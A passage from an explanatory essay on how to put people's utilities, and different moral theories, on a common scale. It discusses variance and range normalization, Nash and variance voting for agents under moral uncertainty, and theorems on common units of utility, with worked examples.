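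Liu, Dong and colleagues claim only that GDPO works as a training method, and these results support that claim. Using it to treat people fairly would require a different argument, because standardizing within a prompt, like any narrow scale, does not account for how much the prompt matters to each group.

### Agents uncertain between moral theories

In 2021, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman standardized several rewards separately, aiming to treat moral theories fairly. In the final version of *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, they train simple agents that divide their credence between utilitarianism and a deontological theory, which judges acts by rules. The two theories have separate reward functions with no common unit. Ecoffet and Lehman adopt a version of the principle of equal say and compare two ways to achieve it.

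The first, Nash voting, gives each theory the same budget of votes to use on actions over a series of decisions. A separate learning program casts each theory's votes, trying to get the best results by that theory's standards. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, not to Nash's bargaining solution, which multiplies gains.

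The second, variance voting, prevents strategic voting by calculating each theory's votes from its actual preferences. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that a theory can expect if the agent takes action a in situation s and then continues with its current policy. The theory's vote for a is

credence × (Q(s, a) − mean of Q over the actions in s) / √(average variance)

where the average covers the situations the agent encounters. These situations depend on the agent's policy, which in turn depends on the scale. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which training never settles on a scale, but in their experiments it did.

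The experiments are versions of the trolley problem on a small grid. In the simplest, a trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one person. Diverting it is a net gain of X − 1 under the utilitarian theory and a loss of 1 under the deontological theory, which counts only harm the agent causes. Under Nash voting, the agent always followed the theory with more credence, however large X was, because each theory used its entire voting budget on the single decision. When the agent faced two such decisions in a row, without knowing how many people the second would involve, its choices became somewhat more sensitive to the stakes.

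Variance voting was already sensitive to the stakes because it averages the variance over different values of X. If X is equally likely to be 2 or 11, the utilitarian gap is 1 or 10, with a root mean square of 7.1, while the deontological gap is always 1. After normalization, saving one person is worth 0.14 under utilitarianism and saving ten is worth 1.41, while the deontological gap is still 1. With equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley only when X is 11.

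A second experiment offers a compromise:

| Action | Utilitarian value | Deontological value |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Under Nash voting, the agent almost never diverted the trolley, because the theory with more credence could always determine the outcome. The agent sometimes diverted it if the voting programs were trained without information about which theory they would face. Under variance voting, the agent chose the compromise whenever the credences were similar.

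Variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one, to the simplest problem. Neither theory favors this action, but it raised the utilitarian variance more, so the agent became less willing to divert the trolley. If X is 10 and this is the agent's only decision, adding the doomsday action raises the credence in utilitarianism above which the agent diverts the trolley from 50% to 77%. Nash voting was unaffected. Removing the doomsday action from the calculation would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman do not see how to extend that solution to more complicated ones.

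They called for tests in more realistic environments. MO-GRPO and GDPO have since normalized the variance of each reward separately in language models, but their rewards were for things like correctness and length, so their results don't show how the method would work between moral theories.

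## Whether a scale can be justified without first deciding whose interests count

Developers can test a reward scale by training a model with it and measuring the model's performance. A group of people can't test a utility scale this way, because any overall measure of how well the group's decisions turn out already compares one member's gains with another's. So the members need reasons for choosing a scale that they can all accept before they agree on how much each person's interests count.

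### What weak requirements allow

Three requirements are hard to reject. The result should not depend on the arbitrary units of anyone's utility function. It should stay the same if people exchange preferences. If everyone likes one option at least as much as another, and someone likes it more, the group should rank it higher.

Let s(u) be any measure of spread that is positive for everyone who isn't indifferent among all the options, and that satisfies

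s(au + b) = a × s(u) for every positive a

Now rank the options by the sum of everyone's u/s(u). Rewriting someone's utilities as au + b changes their term to

(au + b) / (a × s(u)) = u/s(u) + b/(a × s(u))

which adds the same constant to every option and leaves the ranking alone. Exchanging preferences only changes the order in which we add the terms. Since every divisor is positive, a change that benefits someone and harms nobody raises the total.

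The range, the standard deviation, the mean difference, the median deviation and the mean-max and mean-min gaps all qualify as s. So does any mixture of the form

s = (standard deviation)^k × (range)^(1 − k)

Setting k to 0 gives range normalization and 1 gives variance normalization, but any other value of k also meets the requirements. For Ann and Bob, whose ranges are equal, r is 1.44^k. P wins when k is below 0.61, Q wins when it is between 0.61 and 1.71, and R wins above that. Choosing k appropriately can give Bob any positive weight relative to Ann. The three requirements therefore place no limit on r unless two people have exactly the same preferences.

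Each familiar scheme makes people equal in some respect. The entries for mean-difference and variance assume that every pair of options is equally likely to be nearly tied for first place.

| Scheme | What it makes equal |
|---|---|
| Range | Gap between worst and best option |
| Mean-max | Gain from choosing instead of leaving the choice to chance |
| Mean-min | Gain from a random choice instead of the worst option |
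| Median-deviation | Average distance from the median option |
| Mean-difference | Chance that a little extra weight changes the decision |
| Variance | Expected gain from a little extra weight |
| Marginal value | Value of an extra $100 |
| Poverty line | Value of an extra dollar at the line |
| Random dictator | Gain from deciding alone instead of drawing lots for who decides |
| Nash product | Gain over the fallback from the selected option |

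Ann and Bob can't be equal in all these respects at once. If their ranges are equal, her standard deviation is 44% larger than his. Requiring equal treatment of the group's members is therefore not enough to determine a scale.

### Sen's charge of arbitrariness

In 1970, Amartya Sen called the argument for the zero-one rule's fairness "dubious" because "there are other systems with comparable symmetry" (quoted in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*). His example was the rule that amounts to mean-min normalization.

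Sen's example is open to the reply that mean-min normalization is less symmetrical than the zero-one rule, since it gave Omar five times Hannah's weight in the choice of a kitchen colour. The reply doesn't defeat his broader point, because he could have used variance normalization or any mixture of variance and range, all of which treat reversed preferences alike.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that we can judge a scale by whether it gives everyone an equal say, as well as by symmetry. They offer a minimal test for methods that combine moral theories. If a decision-maker is very confident in a theory, whatever that theory is, the method should not generally recommend actions that are very bad according to it. This test can exclude an extreme scale without an exact measure of influence, but it can't decide between variance and mean-difference normalization.

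That choice does need a measure of influence, and the three distances from indifference led to three different options for Ann and Bob. Someone could repeat Sen's charge against these measures, but it is weaker there because people can give reasons for caring about how much a decision matters to someone as well as how often they get their way. However, those reasons only help to choose a scale for a group that already wants to equalize influence. They don't show that the group should equalize influence rather than reduce suffering.

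### Which premise fixes the weights

Formal theorems appear to avoid the problem by deriving a scale from general conditions. We can test this with two hypothetical critics of range normalization. Vera agrees that weights should depend only on preferences but would equalize variances instead of ranges. Walter thinks the resident with a sleep disorder should count for more than the one who dislikes the colour of the night bus, even though both would accept the same gambles.

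| Work | Premise that fixes the weights | Vera's view | Walter's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhillon and Mertens; Börgers and Choo | Opinions of redundant options don't affect weights, and weights follow preferences when people exchange them | Rejects the condition on redundant options | Rejects the condition on exchanges |
| Karni and Weymark | Strength of preference is a difference in the probability of one's best outcome over one's worst | Rejects it | Rejects it |
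| *Quantifying Inefficiency* | Differences in score stay fixed if everyone's best option and worst undominated option keep their values | Rejects it | Rejects the anonymity condition that accompanies it |
| Fleurbaey and Zuber | Moving money from someone above the poverty line to someone below it never makes things worse | Rejects it | Accepts it only if the line allows for differences in need |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Everyone should have the same expected gain from extra weight, measured on the selected scale | Accepts it | Rejects it |

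Walter objects to anonymity as these theorems define it. Their condition covers exchanges of preferences rather than exchanges of welfare, so it differs from the widely accepted idea that it shouldn't matter who receives a benefit. If the two residents have the same pattern of preferences, they must have the same weight, which makes the sleep disorder irrelevant from the start. Walter can reject this condition and still accept that equal suffering deserves equal concern.

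Karni and Weymark accept that if there is an objective measure of each person's well-being, their rule would probably not maximize its sum. They answer that a rule based on that measure would respond to differences in people's capacity for well-being, and their premise is that these differences have no moral significance. Walter thinks the differences matter, so he has no reason to accept that premise. Karni and Weymark don't claim that their theorem is a compelling argument for using relative utilitarianism.

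They also point out that they reason in the opposite direction from Börgers and Choo, who start from the planner's indifference and infer how the planner compares two people's gains. Neither inference provides independent evidence that the two people have the same amount at stake.

Vera could replace the condition in *Quantifying Inefficiency* with one that keeps score differences the same whenever everyone's standard deviation stays the same. A score based on average variance-normalized utility meets this new condition and the paper's other five. The original condition handles dominated options better, but that is irrelevant to whether Walter's resident suffers more.

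Walter mainly learns from the theorems which premise he disagrees with, but they can still change someone else's mind. Vera, for example, may not have noticed that under variance normalization, Bob's opinion of the redundant option T can change the winner from Q to P. She has a reason to switch if that bothers her more than the fate of Sophie's family bothers a defender of equal ranges.

### A common unit of utility

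The theorems in the table select a scale by imposing conditions on the group. Caradonna and Raines look for something outside people's preferences that could serve as a common measure. They quote Kenneth Arrow's question about utilitarian sums, "What are those objects we are adding up?"

Their measuring stick is a change that can be larger or smaller, such as giving everyone t more units of some good. Write φₜ(x) for the result of making a change of size t from a starting point x. A change of size 0 must do nothing, and a change of size 2 followed by one of size 3 must have the same result as a change of size 5. The change is a common unit for a set of utility functions if

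u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every person, every starting point, and every feasible t. It can be a shift in probability rather than a physical transfer. Everyone must like it, and making the same change to two gambles must never reverse anyone's preference between them.

Every suitably smooth utility function has a unit of this kind, and choosing the unit fixes the function up to an added constant. For one person, choosing a unit therefore amounts to choosing a scale. The restriction comes from requiring the same change to serve as everyone's unit. When one does, Caradonna and Raines claim only that a planner can consistently treat people's utilities as measured in that unit, not that people feel equal satisfaction from it.

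Once there is a common unit, they prove that a planner must add the utilities if the ranking meets four conditions:

- Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number, or adding a constant to anyone's, changes nothing.
- The ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's utilities for those two.
- The ranking respects unanimity.
- Exchanging people's utility functions changes nothing.

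Here anonymity applies to utility functions that already have a common unit. Walter could accept anonymity as long as the unit reflects how much people suffer.

### Testing a scale for a common unit

Caradonna and Raines use gradients to test whether a common unit exists. A person's gradient lists how quickly their utility rises as each feature of the outcome changes. Under a mild regularity condition, a common unit exists unless, at some outcome, one can multiply the gradients by numbers that add up to 1 and get products that sum to zero. For expected utilities, the gradients are the same everywhere, so passing the test means that some shift in probability would add the same amount to everyone's utility.

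Ann's and Bob's variance-normalized utilities pass the common-unit test. Moving 5.7% of the probability from T to U adds 0.1 to Ann's utility and nothing to Bob's. Moving 5.9% from S to T adds 0.1 to Bob's and nothing to Ann's. Making both shifts adds 0.1 to each utility, which provides a common unit. But combining the shifts in other proportions provides one for any other positive relative weight r, so the test doesn't rule out any positive weight. Caradonna and Raines show more generally that if people's gradients are independent of each other, every choice of utility functions has a common unit, at least near any given starting point.

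The test becomes useful when people's preferences are related. Suppose Carol's utility for each option is the sum of Ann's and Bob's original numbers, so she values P at 140 and Q at 135. One unit of variance-normalized utility is 42.5 points for Ann and 29.4 for Bob, so a shift that gives each of them one unit gives Carol 71.9 points. Her standard deviation is 50.9 points, so she gains 1.41 units. No shift can therefore give all three people the same gain.

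Variance normalization fails in this way whenever one person's utility is a positive combination of two others' and those two have different preferences. The standard deviation of a sum is smaller than the sum of the standard deviations unless the two utilities vary in perfect proportion. Range normalization also fails here, because Carol's range is 140 rather than 200. It would pass if everyone had the same best and worst options, since a shift from worst to best would then be a common unit. Mean-min normalization passes here because all three people rank S last, so a shift from S to a random option is a common unit.

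The failure has limited bearing on the group's decision, because dividing Ann's, Bob's and Carol's original utilities by 1.38, 1 and 2.38 gives them a common unit and ranks every gamble exactly as variance normalization does. A defender of variance normalization can also reply that the scale is meant to give people equal influence, which doesn't require a shift that everyone values equally. Still, the result shows that one unit on a variance-normalized scale need not correspond to any change that a whole group could receive.

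### Which sums remain

For some larger groups, Caradonna and Raines can list every possible common unit. They consider gambles over sums of money and assume everyone prefers more money to less, so people agree about the best and worst prizes. People's preferences must also vary enough. With six prizes, six people are enough if five have independent preferences and the sixth person's utility depends on all five of theirs.

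The possible units then fall into a few types:

- **A fixed shift of probability.** The planner moves probability from some prizes to others. This gives a weighted sum of expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and the chosen shift determines the weights. If the shift is from the worst prize to the best, everyone's range is equal and the result is relative utilitarianism.
- **A proportional shift away from the worst prize.** The planner multiplies the probability of every other prize by the same factor. Each person's utility is then the logarithm of their gain over the worst prize, so adding utilities amounts to maximizing the Nash product with that prize as the fallback.
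- **A combination of the two.** Each person's utility is the logarithm of their gain plus a constant, up to a common factor that can be negative.

Ann and Bob can illustrate the combined rules, although with only two people many other rules would also be possible. Suppose we measure each person's gain from S and add a constant b to both gains before multiplying them. P scores (100 + b)(40 + b) and Q scores (75 + b)(60 + b). Q wins when b is below 100, as it does under Nash's rule, and P wins when b is above 100, as it does under equal ranges.

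The list excludes adding up the square roots of expected utilities, or infinitely many other numerical representations of the same preferences. This helps answer an objection by Sen and John Weymark, who pointed out that preferences satisfying Harsanyi's axioms don't have to be represented by expected utilities. In these groups, anyone who wants a common unit has to use expected utilities or their logarithms.

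But the remaining rules differ on equality as well as weights. Suppose two people both value the best prize at 100 and the worst at 0, and a third prize is worth 90 to one of them and 10 to the other. An even gamble between the best and worst prizes is worth 50 to each. With equal weights, the gamble and the third prize both sum to 100. Nash's rule selects the gamble, because its product of gains is 2,500 and the third prize's is 900. A combined rule with a negative factor can instead minimize the product of *shortfalls* from the best prize, which selects the unequal third prize because 10 × 90 is less than 50 × 50. All three rules have a common unit.

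### Why the unit needs a further reason

Caradonna and Raines say that when several common units exist, choosing among them requires additional economic or normative considerations. Their tax reform example shows how much can depend on that choice. Three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their income, respectively, on good 1 and the rest on good 2. Reform A taxes good 1, reform B taxes good 2, and both raise the same revenue.

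Caradonna and Raines define the unit as a proportional increase in everything a household consumes. The total loss is 0.65 under A and 0.88 under B, so the planner selects A. They compare this with money-metric utility, which measures how much money a household would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. On that measure the total loss is 1.55 under A and 1.31 under B, which favours B. They reject this result because the money-metric utilities in the example have no common unit.

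Yet another unit that passes their test also favours B. In the example, a household that spends a share θ of its income on good 1 has preferences that this function represents:

u = √x₂ + √(θ/(1 − θ)) × √x₁

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts it consumes. An increase of 1 in √x₂ adds 1 to every household's utility, so these functions have a common unit. The losses are now 0.75 under A and 0.66 under B. The planner has to decide whether to count equal proportional gains equally or to use the less familiar unit, and the households' preferences don't settle the matter.

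The theory is least helpful when people's interests conflict completely. In the choice between tea for Mia and freedom for Noor, every shift in probability benefits one woman and harms the other, so no change can be a common unit. Adding a third option, in which both are tortured, allows changes that benefit both. Their preferences are now independent, so every choice of utility functions passes the test, including one that makes Mia's taste for tea outweigh Noor's freedom.

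### Three aims for a scale

Whether these gaps are serious depends on what the scale is for. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three aims: to report how people's utilities or moral theories really compare, to replace the true comparison with a fairer one, or to provide a common scale where no true comparison exists. They don't choose among them, since they want to compare statistical scales rather than defend the whole approach.

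A scale meant to report true comparisons between people can be false. Suppose someone has two unmarked thermometers, one in Oslo and one in Singapore, and puts them on one scale by setting their highest readings over a year equal and their lowest readings equal. The scale would imply that the two cities have equally large seasonal changes, when Oslo's are much larger. Likewise, Mia and Noor don't have the same amount at stake just because a formula gives them equal ranges.

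The justification therefore has to include evidence about people beyond the structure of their preferences, such as similarities between their brains or the effects of an illness. Without such evidence, equal spreads are at most a best guess. Ignorance gives no more reason to expect equal ranges than equal variances, and the guess should change as soon as someone learns about the sleep disorder. Accurate reporting is possible without first deciding whose interests deserve priority, but it requires facts that none of the statistical schemes use.

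**Correcting comparisons for fairness.** Here the true comparison may be known, and the defender has to explain why the group should depart from it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a decision-maker who has a one-in-a-million credence in a theory that forbids lying unless the lie provides a benefit as great as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. She is otherwise certain of utilitarianism. The natural comparison assumes that both theories place the same value on saving a life. The expected cost of a lie is then

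0.000001 × 10¹⁰⁰ = 10⁹⁴ lives

so she should not lie even to save billions of people. If she finds this unacceptable, she can use a different scale for making decisions without denying that the original comparison was correct.

This argument supports some correction, but not necessarily equal spreads. Suppose a utility monster has 2,500 times as much at stake as each of 99 other people, all of whom disagree with it. On the true scale, the monster gets its way. Equalizing ranges reduces its weight to that of one person. Dividing everyone's true utilities by the square root of their range reduces its weight to that of 50 people, so the other 99 still prevail. A group that wants to prevent domination but still give larger stakes more weight could prefer this partial correction. How far to correct depends on how much more a greater interest should count, which is an ethical question.

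If there is no fact about who gains more, a group can still agree on a scale, and the scale can't be wrong about that. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention range voting as a procedure that people might understand this way. The members need reasons to accept the procedure, which can include its simplicity, its resistance to lying, or the absence of any better proposal.

Ann and Bob may still disagree about which scale to use, because Ann wants one that selects P and Bob wants one that selects R. They could try to choose a scale before knowing which of them will have which preferences. But they would then have to make the comparison they were trying to avoid, weighing the gain from P to someone with Ann's preferences against the gain from R to someone with Bob's.

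Agreement is easier when a scale benefits everyone by their own standards. In the earlier example of the city and the sofa, Ann's stakes are 90 and 10 and Bob's are 20 and 40. If Bob's stakes are multiplied by r before summing, Ann gets the city when 90 is more than 20r, and Bob gets the sofa when 40r is more than 10. Any r between 0.25 and 4.5 meets both conditions, so it leaves both better off than coin flips would. They can accept any scale in that interval without deciding whose interests count for more.

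Ann and Bob have no such agreement on P, Q or R if the alternative is a coin flip between P and R, which is worth 50 to Ann and 70 to Bob. Bob would rather flip the coin if a scale selects P or Q, since both are worth less than 70 to him, and Ann would rather flip it if the scale selects R, which is worth nothing to her.
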